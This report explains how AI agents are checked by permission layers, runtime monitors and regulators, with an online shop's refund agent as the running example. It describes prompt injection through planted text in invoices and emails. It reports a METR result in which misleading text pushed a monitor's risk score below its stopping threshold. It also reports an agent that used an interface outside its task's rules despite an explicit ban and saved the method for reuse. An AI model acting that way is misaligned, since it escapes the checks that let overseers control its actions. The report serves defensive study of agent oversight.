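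A narrow tool can still have wide effects. The shop's email tool only sends email, but the agent could use it to make promises, threaten customers or mislead them. The shop could restrict the agent to templates such as "We refunded $__ on __", with the blanks filled from payment records. A program could then check every message exactly, but the agent couldn't answer an unusual complaint, which may be why the shop wanted an agent. Approval within a narrow action space is most convincing for tasks where the shop can accept this loss of flexibility.

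### Whether a general agent can have a useful boundary

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can predict, for every agent, whether it will run a dangerous program. Suppose an agent runs a harmless program, then runs a dangerous one if the first finishes. An algorithm that could always predict whether such an agent was safe could also predict whether any given program would finish. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

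A list of approved tools doesn't solve this if one of the tools can run code. If the shop gives its agent a Python tool to add up refunds, the list permits every call to it, and any danger is in the code the agent sends. Limits on time and memory can make the problem solvable in principle, but Franco and Gershenson show that it is then PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows how to solve it quickly in general.

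These results are less damaging than the paper's title suggests. They rule out a check that blocks every dangerous program and nothing else, but allow a stricter check that also blocks some harmless ones. Franco and Gershenson prove that every certification method fails to certify some safe agent. The agent in one of their proofs keeps checking whether it has been certified and would misbehave only if it had been, so a regulator loses little by refusing to approve it. The shop can also restrict what code can affect instead of predicting what it will compute. Code without network access or payment credentials can't issue a refund, whatever it calculates.

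A better argument for this position is that restrictions make a general agent less useful. Someone who wants an agent to book travel, write software and manage accounts has to give it broad access, and each restriction rules out something they might want it to do. Some instructions also cannot be stated exactly. Mirto and colleagues give the example of "escalate appropriately", whose meaning depends on context.

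A general agent can still have partial boundaries, such as a $500 monthly spending limit or a block on access to medical files. These limits can be useful and checkable, but they leave other harms uncovered, so an approval based on them would have to state which harms it covers.

### Judging competence instead

Hospitals rely on exams, supervised practice and a record of good work instead of listing every action a doctor may take, and they expect doctors to use judgement when no rule applies. Some people would assess agents in the same way, and FDA has made a proposal of this kind. The approach has an advantage for tasks such as writing honest emails, for which nobody can write an exact boundary. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into regular use, with higher requirements for agents that act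 without human review.

One objection is that exams designed for people may be less informative about AI than about people. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks, notes that OpenAI's 2024 model o1-preview scored 96% on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Evidence from clinical use was much scarcer, and an earlier review had found only four peer-reviewed studies of such use. Tests of complete tasks would be more informative, but Rabanser and colleagues found that agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again.

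Copies of an agent also tend to make the same mistakes. A careless employee affects only some of the shop's customers, but a weakness in a model affects every customer it deals with. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed test runs in which agents doing different tasks came across the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of them took the same external action as a result.

Professionals are also personally responsible for their work and can lose their licences. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* points out that an AI recommendation can't replace a clinician's duty of care. The company that uses or built an agent would have to answer for its mistakes.

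Even good evidence of competence only helps the shop estimate how often the agent errs, without limiting what it can do. If staff review 3,000 of the agent's emails and find none misleading, the rule of three puts the true rate below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. An agent that sends 500 emails a day could still mislead a customer about every other day.

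## How permission checks and runtime monitors for agents work

The harness around the shop's agent needs a layer that checks each call the agent makes and carries out only those that pass. As in Simplex and ASTM F3269, this layer monitors an untrusted component, but it checks separate calls instead of a continuous stream of steering commands.

### One refund from proposal to log

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and the agent proposes an $80 refund. A complete layer would take the proposal through six steps:

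| Step | What the layer checks for the refund | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The request comes from the complaints agent, working on this customer's case | Reject |
| Permission | This agent may use the refund tool | Reject |
| Policy | The amount is within the $100 limit and today's budget, and goes to the card that paid | Reject or ask a person |
| Evidence | Current records show a delivered kettle and no earlier refund | Read the records again |
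| Decision | Every required check has passed | Hold the payment |
| Log | The layer can record the call, the evidence, the rules in force and the result | Hold the payment |

If everything passes, the layer calls the payment system itself. The agent never holds the payment password, so it can't skip the checks by paying directly.

Ordinary access control checks identity, permission and some policy. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, point out that it can't show whether current evidence justifies a particular action. For example, an agent might have permission to use the refund tool and issue an $80 refund that is under the limit, even though the customer has already been refunded.

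The layer also has to get its facts from sources other than the agent. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that takes facts only from tool results and the customer's own messages. If the agent claims that the customer has confirmed a change, the claim has no effect. This also helps against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads.

### Stopping, asking and undoing

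When NOMOS refuses a call, it returns an error that names the rule and the policy sentence behind it. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a mode that works similarly. According to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, the agent tries a safer approach after a refusal, and the system asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

Asking a person works only if someone suitable is available. Zabolotnii gives the example of an agent that prepares a medication order from an out-of-date list of the patient's medicines. Because the list is out of date, a check fails and the system fetches the list again, up to a retry limit. A qualified clinician must then approve the order. If nobody can answer before the deadline, the system waits or stops, and never treats silence as approval. The approval also lapses if the order or the list changes before the agent acts.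 Waiting can also do harm by delaying treatment.

Undoing an action is often only a partial remedy. He and Yu want every proposed change to include instructions for reversing it. A new firewall rule is easy to delete, but the network may already have been open to attackers for an hour. The shop can ask a customer to return a duplicate refund, but it can't make the customer forget a misleading email.

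### Fixed and adjustable permissions

The permission step needs a list of what the agent may use. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a behaviour certificate that declares which tools, files and commands are available to an agent. The agent's developer can issue the certificate, or the company that uses the agent can inspect the agent and sign a certificate itself. The certificate therefore declares the agent's limits and is not an outside assessor's finding that the agent is safe.

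In one example from Neelou and colleagues, a company uses an assistant to extract payment details from invoices, and a certificate limits the assistant to reading. An invoice with hidden instructions could still mislead the assistant, but it couldn't schedule a payment. The shop can't use a limit that strict, because its agent has to pay refunds, and a list of permitted tools doesn't show which refunds are due. Neelou and colleagues warn that a badly configured certificate can create a false sense of security, and they report no measurements of how well certificates work.

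A fixed list also has to cover the hardest task the agent might get, so for most tasks it allows more than the agent needs. *AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) describes a system that adjusts the agent's configuration to each task. The agent starts with few tools and a small limit on how much text it can read. If a separate check finds that the agent has failed, the system works out what was missing and adds only that. If a permission was missing, the system can request it but can't grant it. After the agent succeeds, the system can repeat the task with less to find out what the agent didn't need.

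A test of AgentBetta on 58 tasks used a predictable program in place of the language model, so it evaluated the adjustment method and not a working agent. AgentBetta completed 53 tasks, a version with everything available from the start completed 54, and an agent that kept the small starting configuration completed four. The median task under AgentBetta used an eighth of the text allowance and no tools, compared with five tools for the full version. With real models the results were mixed. In 16 runs on programming tasks, AgentBetta succeeded once and a specialized programming agent succeeded 12 times.

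The evidence on permissions is thinner. Babu tried 2,393 single reductions after successful runs. The agent could still finish after 56% of them, but none of the reductions removed a permission. In the tests with real models, no forbidden action went through, but every agent ran behind the same permission layer, so Babu credits the layer rather than AgentBetta.

### Approval tied to current evidence

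Evidence can go out of date between approval and action. The Sovereign Assurance Boundary, which He and Yu designed for agents that manage cloud services and networks, deals with this by issuing a certificate for each change. Suppose an agent submits a request to open a firewall port to end an outage. The system turns the request into a contract that specifies the firewall, the port and how to reverse the change. It attaches evidence, such as the incident ticket and the current settings, and scores the possible consequences as a weighted sum of five risks: how many systems the change affects, what extra privileges it needs, how sensitive the data are, how hard it is to reverse, and how much is unknown.

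The score helps determine who has to approve. Restarting a replaceable server may need only a rule check, whereas the firewall change needs several automated validators and human signatures. If the change passes, the system signs a certificate that covers only this contract, this evidence and a limited time. A separate program, the broker, then checks the certificate and compares the evidence with the live firewall. If someone has changed the settings or revoked the certificate in the meantime, the broker refuses. Otherwise it makes the change and logs the result.

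He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 contracts that three engineers had labelled, and ran the whole set five times, which gave 2,500 attempts:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe changes approved | 0.4% |
| Approval route matched the engineers' choice | 96.8% |
| Reduction in human approvals, compared with asking a person every time | 68.2% |
| Typical time for a rule check | 1.8 milliseconds |
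| Typical time with validators | 185 milliseconds |

If the 0.4% refers to all attempts, the system made ten unsafe approvals, which could come from just two contracts that it approved every time. Running the same contracts again provides no evidence about kinds of change that the set left out. The prototype ran on one workstation with simulated cloud services, and He and Yu give no separate rate for safe changes that it refused.

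Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contract ties an agent's authority more directly to evidence. An important action can go ahead only if every mandatory check passes, such as checks that the information is current and that any required reviewer has approved. A result of "unknown" counts as a failure, and good results on other checks can't make up for it.

Some systems add up risk scores instead of letting any single check block an action. In one software vendor's example, the three weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the system blocks an action when the total reaches 0.6. Zabolotnii applied these weights to file changes proposed by a programming agent. A file with a password in it triggered only the detector worth 0.30, so the change went through. With yes-or-no detectors, a weighted total always gives the same results as separate checks only if its threshold is no higher than the smallest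 weight, here 0.25.

Separate checks can still miss many harmful changes. Of 87 that Zabolotnii prepared, the checks let seven through at first and none after corrections. An AI model from another company then wrote new cases without seeing the checks, and 35 of 79 harmful changes got through. Zabolotnii set aside some of these as faults in the test or outside what the detectors were meant to find, which left 16 of 62, or about a quarter. A well-tuned weighted total let through the same changes, because neither method can block a problem that no detector recognizes. The rise from none to about a quarter is a good reason to distrust results on cases that a system's designer wrote.

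### Turning a written policy into rules

NOMOS automates most of the work of writing rules for the policy step. A language model reads the company's policy and proposes rules in a fixed format, such as "block this tool while the ticket is basic economy". Ordinary code checks the proposed rules and later enforces them without calling a model.

The checks on the rules were essential. One shop's policy told the agent to identify the customer at the start of each conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer, so no conversation could have continued. A program can find this mistake by comparing the rule with the list of tools. When Yu and colleagues switched off all such checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

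Other mistakes appear only when someone tests a rule on real conversations. A phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model produced a rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills for which the agent should send them. Yu and colleagues tested the rule on recordings of successful conversations and found that it would have refused 47 of 49 requests.

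They then tested NOMOS on τ²-bench, an independent benchmark of simulated customer service that comes with its own written policies. The agent could change bookings or orders, and a separate set of handwritten rules counted the violations:

| | Airline, no checks | Airline, NOMOS | Shop, no checks | Shop, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke a rule | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
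| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without breaking a rule | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Each check took about three microseconds. On the airline tasks, the agent made only a third as many changes with NOMOS, because the layer refused 226 attempts. It still completed at least as many tasks, since a forbidden change usually makes a task fail, while a refusal lets the agent look for a correct solution. The rise in completed tasks from 39.2% to 47.6% could be due to chance, but the larger rise in tasks completed without a violation probably isn't.

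The shop result depends on how one reads the policy. NOMOS requires a new "yes" from the customer for every change. Under a looser reading, where one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, the agent without checks completed 47.1% of tasks properly, and NOMOS made almost no difference.

NOMOS also blocked some actions it should have allowed. The airline's policy bans flight changes for basic economy passengers but allows cabin upgrades, and NOMOS blocked both. The handwritten rules contained the same mistake, so they matched all 228 of NOMOS's airline refusals in one comparison. Yu and colleagues found the error when they had another AI model read the full policy and review a sample of the refusals. A second set of rules is a weak check on the first if the same people wrote both or if their writers interpreted the policy in the same way.

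*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another system that enforces written policies. Yu and colleagues report that it raised the success rate on τ²-bench from 58% to 98%, but on only six selected tasks.

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, shows more clearly what such rules can cost. Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS on its banking tasks with Progent, in which a language model writes new rules for each task:

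| | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0% | 70.8% |

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own. They revised the banking policy after it blocked too much ordinary work. The zero also excludes 8 of 288 attacked runs in which the agent made a payment that the attack had prompted, but to a recipient the policy allowed.

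In one ordinary task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. NOMOS refused, because an attacker could also put an account number in a document. *ActGov* (2026) describes this as a general problem for rule-based defences on AgentDojo, since many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on details it finds while reading. Across the benchmark's four settings, NOMOS lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 5 to 76 percentage points, and most companies would switch the rules off if the drop were near the top of that range.

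### Checks by another AI model

No rule can determine whether an email is misleading, but another AI model can at least assess it, though this usually takes longer. Yu and colleagues built a version in which a language model read the whole conversation before each change. The agent completed about as many airline tasks as it did under the rules (47.2% compared with 47.6%), but the average conversation took 37 seconds instead of 21. Results also depended on the checking model. With one that a company could run on its own computers, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on only 16% of tasks, compared with 32% under the rules.

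Claude Code uses rules and a model to decide which actions to allow. It applies the user's allow and deny rules first, as claudefa.st's *auto mode* explains. It then allows edits in the working folder and actions that only read files, and a model checks everything else. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company added the model because people who have to approve every action stop paying attention, while a sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, needs new settings for each new ability.

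Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic placed dangerous commands among routine ones. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the model caught 89%.

besthub.dev's *What Problem Does Claude Code's Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives more of Anthropic's figures. The model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real requests. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial data leaks and 17% of 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With only 52 cases, the true rate for such actions could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic sells Claude Code and ran these tests itself, but the comparison with human approval is still informative because many companies would otherwise rely on it.

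A model's judgement is evidence that an action is safe, not proof. A rule check can establish that a refund is no more than $100, but a model that classifies an email as honest is making a prediction, and nobody can list the conditions under which it will be wrong. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, review 159 changes that their handwritten rules had already scored, and it disagreed with the rules on 77. In 30 of these cases, the model had the facts wrong, according to the records. For example, it treated bookings made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation period. In three other cases, the model was right and the rules had missed a violation. Its judgements were useful for identifying changes to recheck, but would have been poor final decisions.

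A monitor's judgement of the same action can also change. Zabolotnii cites an experiment by the evaluation group METR in which misleading text in the conversation lowered a monitor's average risk score for a harmful action from 8.1 to 3.7 out of 10. In 12 of 30 runs, the score fell below the threshold for stopping the action. Zabolotnii would therefore let a poor score reduce an agent's freedom to act, but would never let a good score replace a mandatory check.

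### Guards on tasks with several steps

Developers also train guard models to recognize unsafe behaviour, and newer benchmarks test them on whole tasks. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) describes two, TraceSafe and ATBench, that include risks which emerge only over several tool calls. Zabolotnii reports that in TraceSafe's tests, a guard's success depended more on how its input was structured than on which model was used. A guard with a good published score might therefore do worse on a company's own logs, so the company would have to test it on them.

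*StepGuard* (2026) distinguishes detecting a problem in a finished task from preventing it. A guard that reviews a finished task can use every result, while one that has to act in time has only the history and the next proposed call. The second guard must also avoid stopping safe work. For example, it should let an agent continue if the agent reads an email with hidden instructions and ignores them, even though the email was dangerous.

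More elaborate guards aren't necessarily better. *ToolSafe* (2026) compared its own guard model with AGrail, a guard that is itself an agent. AGrail took about eight times as long per check and performed substantially worse. The comparison somewhat favoured the guard model, because it used ToolSafe's own benchmark of general tool use, and guards like AGrail are typically designed for narrower settings.

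Tests with a live agent are hard to interpret if few attacks succeed even without a guard. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) ran 949 attacked AgentDojo tasks under each condition, with a model judging every proposed call. One judge reduced the number of successful attacks, and another had no detectable effect. But only 45 attacks (4.7%) had succeeded without any guard, and 560 of the tasks were in a setting where none did.

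*Sapien* (2026) avoids this problem by assuming that an attacker already controls the agent, then checking whether the rules permit any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. *Bounded Agents* (2026) made a similar assumption in a live test by inserting the attacker's call directly into the agent's run. Its permission layer stopped all but 18 (3%) of the 609 attacks. This test gives better evidence about the layer than an ordinary one, because the model's own caution can't hide a gap in the rules.

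### Actions outside the checked channel

He and Yu assume that cloud services accept changes only from their broker. If the shop's agent could also log in to the payment system through a web browser, the rules on its refund tool would not apply to what it did in the browser.

Zabolotnii describes a reported incident of this kind, in which an agent found an interface outside the rules of its task, used it despite an explicit instruction not to, and saved the method for later. Its developers concluded that such agents need narrower access and independent checks on what has actually changed. The shop could run such a check every night by comparing the bank's list of refunds with the layer's log, since any refund missing from the log must have bypassed the layer.

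A layer that checks tool calls also can't prevent harm that needs no tool call, such as bad advice in a chat reply. One of the few attack goals that succeeded against NOMOS required only that the agent's answer contain certain text.

Nobody has yet shown that these checks reduce harm in real use. Studies mostly count blocked calls and completed tasks in simulations, and some of the blocked calls would have been harmless or caught by staff anyway. Zabolotnii proposes a more realistic study. Researchers would have two qualified reviewers label records of real tasks, and would add one fault to a copy of each record. They would compare a full system with one that has the same detectors, and count harmful actions, wrongful refusals and delays.

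Such a study would still cover only faults the researchers had thought of. The shop could learn more from its own records by comparing wrong refunds and misleading emails per 1,000 complaints before and after it installed the layer. People have had little time to collect such records. Of the 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems that Mirto and colleagues reviewed, 209 date from 2025 or 2026.

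## How regulators are approving AI agents so far

Some regulators have let AI agents into medical care before anyone has collected many such records. The FDA has cleared an insulin-management device that includes what its maker calls an agent, and Utah allows AI systems to prescribe certain drugs. Neither the FDA nor Utah has general rules for approving agents. In August 2026, the FDA began asking the public what its rules should be.

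### FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI accepts open-ended requests and can answer the same request in different ways. The paper contains 26 questions and isn't guidance, even in draft. FDA says it is not proposing a change in policy, and it leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

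Formal policy could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance took several years to follow. FDA authorized the first change plans in 2020, before Congress had given them a legal basis. Individual clearances may likewise shape the rules for agents before formal policy is issued.

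The paper proposes to place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four levels of independence:

- information that doesn't direct an action, such as a score for the risk of heart disease
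- information that does, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
- actions that a clinician supervises
- actions that the software takes by itself

Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low on the grid, while advice on adjusting an insulin dose is high, although both are only information. Software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. Adrienne Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ordinary risk analysis, which multiplies the severity of a harm by its probability. Independence stands in for probability because a wrong output is more likely to cause harm if nobody checks it.

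FDA would judge a function by what it does, so adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction wouldn't lower the function's position. The position can also change during a conversation. For example, a patient might ask a chatbot what a blood pressure drug does and, ten messages later, whether to skip tonight's dose. FDA is considering testing whole conversations. It would count both too little and too much caution as errors, since a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency room also does harm.

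The grid helps FDA decide how closely to examine a device, but Covington notes that FDA doesn't say what evidence each region would require or how the regions correspond to its existing device classes. The grid also doesn't limit what an agent may do. An agent might have several functions that each sit low on the grid and still do harm by combining them, like the clinic's agent that looked up a record and emailed it to an outsider.

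### Testing an agent like a doctor

FDA reasons that no test could cover every request to a generative device, just as no medical exam covers every patient a doctor will meet. It is therefore considering a two-stage "competency-based" approach, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes in detail.

The first stage, benchmarking, uses standard tests of up to ten abilities, including recognizing emergencies, staying within the device's purpose, admitting uncertainty, and answering consistently when someone rewords a question. In the second stage, the maker shows that the device works in realistic conditions. The maker could test it on old patient records, run it in a hospital without showing anyone its outputs, use trained actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or conduct a prospective study.

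The FDA would test the finished device, not just the language model. That seems right, because the same model can behave very differently when its instructions, tools or limits change.

One of the ten abilities applies only to agents. The maker would test whether the agent plans within its safety limits, recognizes when a tool has failed, and stops for a human decision before doing something irreversible. Suppose an agent managing a patient's blood pressure treatment asks the laboratory's system for a potassium result and receives an empty reply. It should treat this as a failed request, not a normal result, and wait for a doctor before sending a new prescription to the pharmacy.

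A benchmark can measure these habits without enforcing them. Pharmacy software that rejects any order without a doctor's signature would make the agent wait for one, as long as the agent can't sign orders itself. Recognizing a failed tool is harder to enforce from outside the agent. A program can reject an empty result, but it may not detect a plausible result that belongs to another patient. The FDA asks whether agents need further evaluation or oversight, but doesn't propose a separate framework for them.

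For open-ended answers, FDA also needs something to compare the device with, and it suggests the consensus of a panel of clinicians or a median clinician. Digital Health Insights doubts that an "average clinician" standard would reassure patients or settle who is liable for harm. A device could also match the median clinician's error rate while making more dangerous errors. For some patients, the right comparison may instead be a long wait for a specialist, or no care at all. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, FDA asks whether makers should sometimes use that comparison.

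Lenz thinks the paper skips an earlier step, because a pass mark should be based on a statement of what the device must do, and FDA doesn't explain how a maker should write that statement for a device whose outputs vary.

### Less evidence before release, more monitoring after

FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device if the maker monitors it more closely after release. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule or after a change, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for drift. FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, and who would check those systems.

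Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports lighter requirements before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release measures one version in one group of patients, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in lighter requirements, but its argument is reasonable for software that changes often.

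Whether to accept more uncertainty about a device depends on how many patients a failure reaches before someone finds it. Suppose a device holds 10,000 conversations a week and gives harmful advice in one of every 1,000. If clinicians review a random 50 conversations a week and recognize every harmful one, they will find the first after 20 weeks on average. By then, about 200 patients will have received harmful advice. That might be tolerable for advice about a mild rash, but not for advice about insulin. The case for accepting more uncertainty is therefore strongest where the device's limits already keep mistakes minor.

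FDA may also be slow to use the option. Its guidance on some higher-risk devices already lets manufacturers settle remaining questions about effectiveness with data collected after release, but Lenz writes that FDA has been reluctant to accept such data in practice. Lenz also thinks some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

### When the supplier changes the model

Many of these devices will depend on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that another company supplies and updates. Suppose a maker tests its device in March, and in June the supplier replaces the model that the device calls over the internet. The maker hasn't changed its own code or instructions and may not know about the replacement, but patients are now using a different device from the one it tested.

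This breaks an assumption behind change control, which is that the maker decides when its product changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA is considering a range of requirements for changes to generative devices, from a record in the maker's own quality system to FDA's permission before the change takes effect. FDA asks separately how makers should detect and evaluate a supplier's changes. Some of the possible measures come from FDA's paper and others from Innolitics' advice to makers:

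| Measure | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of updates, by contract | Time to test the new model | The supplier may withdraw the old model before the tests finish |
| Version pinning, which keeps the device on one version of the model | The device stays as the maker tested it | The supplier may stop running that version |
| Repeating the original benchmarks | Evidence that the device still reaches its pass marks | Changes that the benchmarks don't measure |
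| A PCCP | Release of an anticipated change without a new submission | The maker has to plan for a model it hasn't seen |
| A master file | Confidential details of the model for FDA | The supplier can choose not to file one |

In October 2024 Innolitics asked FDA whether nightly performance tests would be enough to catch an unannounced model change. Such tests would reveal a large drop in performance by the next morning, but patients could already have used the new model for up to a day. A small drop could take much longer to show, as with the control chart for the patient monitor. Nightly tests are therefore more useful for checking the supplier's promises than for replacing pinning and notice.

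Under a change plan, the maker could commit to adopting the supplier's next model only if the device passes its original tests again. This would return control of the change to the maker, but a new foundation model may have many abilities that the original tests don't cover. The EU's exception for changes fixed in advance has a similar difficulty, since a maker can hardly describe a change that its supplier hasn't decided on yet.

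The master file would address a different gap, since the device maker may know little about the model. The supplier would send the FDA details such as the model's architecture, its training data sources, its known failures in health care and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. With the supplier's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file without seeing its contents. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that a file wouldn't authorize the model for any medical use, so the maker would still have to prove that its device is safe and effective.

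The file would be voluntary, and FDA acknowledges that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" such information. Innolitics suggests that a good file could help a supplier attract medical customers. That might persuade suppliers with many medical customers, but those that earn most of their income elsewhere have little to gain.

### What the comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, clinicians and companies.

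Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This is a good argument where a doctor sees only the output and can't test the software. It is less convincing where a hospital chooses how to use the device, for example by turning off a confirmation step. The device maker may also be poorly placed to evaluate the device if its supplier tells it little about the model. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation.

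The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the grid in principle. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), however, it asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because otherwise two companies could place similar devices in different regions of the grid. It also warns against sharp boundaries between regions. If a slightly more directive answer required a much larger study, companies would adjust the wording to avoid that study without making the device safer.

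The Chamber also objects to the word "competency" because it suggests that software has a doctor's general ability. It would rather have makers test their software on specific tasks, such as gathering a patient's information or recognizing an emergency. FDA's ten benchmarks already divide competence into parts, so the practical difference may be small. But the Chamber's version would make it easier to approve a device for some tasks and exclude others.

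FDA is also considering whether a device that speaks directly to patients should count as riskier, since patients may be less able to recognize a wrong answer. The Chamber opposes presuming this, arguing that a tool that helps a patient prepare for an appointment is much safer than one that tells the patient to change a dose now. The Chamber is right that the two tools differ, but its example of a safer tool depends on a doctor seeing the patient before anything happens. FDA's concern is reasonable when no doctor does.

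Companies also disagree about how urgently they need new rules. In an earlier round of comments, which RAPS reported in January 2025, the device industry group AdvaMed said FDA's existing framework was probably sufficient. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that many companies are staying with products that FDA doesn't regulate until the agency clarifies what it wants, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." Elad Walach, who runs the medical AI company Aidoc, considered specific guidance helpful but not critical.

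In October 2026, US and UK officials discussed regulating generative AI at an industry conference in Boston. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reported that both countries were working on frameworks better suited to the technology.

### UpDoc's insulin software

FDA had already cleared UpDoc, a device that raises many of these questions, on 23 December 2025 (number K253281). UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced in June 2026 that UpDoc was the first cleared medical software in which patients deal directly with a large language model.

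FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes cloud software with two separate services. The "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" communicates with the patient, who can report blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text. The "Clinical Service" calculates the insulin instructions. The patient's clinician sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the blood sugar targets.

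Suppose a clinician starts a patient on 10 units a day and tells the software to add 2 units when the average morning reading is above target, up to a maximum of 40. The patient can describe the readings in their own words, but once the software has the numbers, the clinician's rule determines the dose.

The summary therefore confirms that the device keeps conversation apart from the clinician's dosing plan, but it never mentions a language model, so it doesn't confirm that the conversation service is one. In September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorized over 1,500 AI devices but none that used generative AI, which conflicts with UpDoc's claim. FDA may regard the conversation as a way of entering data rather than as the function it cleared. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* infers from public records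 that a language model probably collects the facts and passes them to a fixed protocol.

If a language model collects the facts, the dosing rule can still produce a dangerous dose from a wrong number. A patient might say "one-eighteen" and the software might record 180. The rule would then correctly calculate a dose for a reading the patient never had, as with the drone's faulty GPS. The maximum dose limits the damage, but a dose below it can still be too high for that patient on that day.

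The FDA cleared UpDoc as equivalent to d-Nav, an existing system that also gives insulin instructions from a clinician's plan. The evidence in the clearance summary consists of usability studies and software documentation. There was no clinical study, and the summary gives no error rate for the conversation service.

FDA also authorized a change plan for UpDoc that lets the company add languages, insulin products, new ways of entering data, and dosing features such as adjustments for meals. Every update must pass all its software tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose. Data from a new source must exactly match what the patient would have typed.

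The plan also lets UpDoc raise or lower the maximum dose that clinicians can set. Such an approved update would change a limit on what the device can do, so its tests matter more than those for a new screen layout. The changes listed in FDA's summary do not include a new language model. If UpDoc uses a language model and the supplier replaces it, UpDoc would have to decide under the ordinary rules whether it needs a new clearance.

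### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone further by letting software make the prescribing decision. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement that relaxes certain state rules for one company while the state collects evidence. The Utah Department of Commerce says in a notice about one of these pilots that an agreement is not an endorsement or approval of the company's technology. The state has permitted an experiment, which is a weaker judgement than FDA's clearance of a device.

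Utah's first agreement on prescriptions, announced in January 2026, runs for 12 months and lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the agreement covers 191 common drugs, including birth control and psychiatric drugs. The software can issue renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. When the software approves a renewal, it sends the prescription directly to the pharmacy.

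According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software can renew that class by itself. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the state senator who sponsored the law behind these agreements said the pilot reinforced the principle of "doctor, not device". That principle describes the first stage well, but in the second stage the patient usually receives the drug without a doctor having looked at the renewal.

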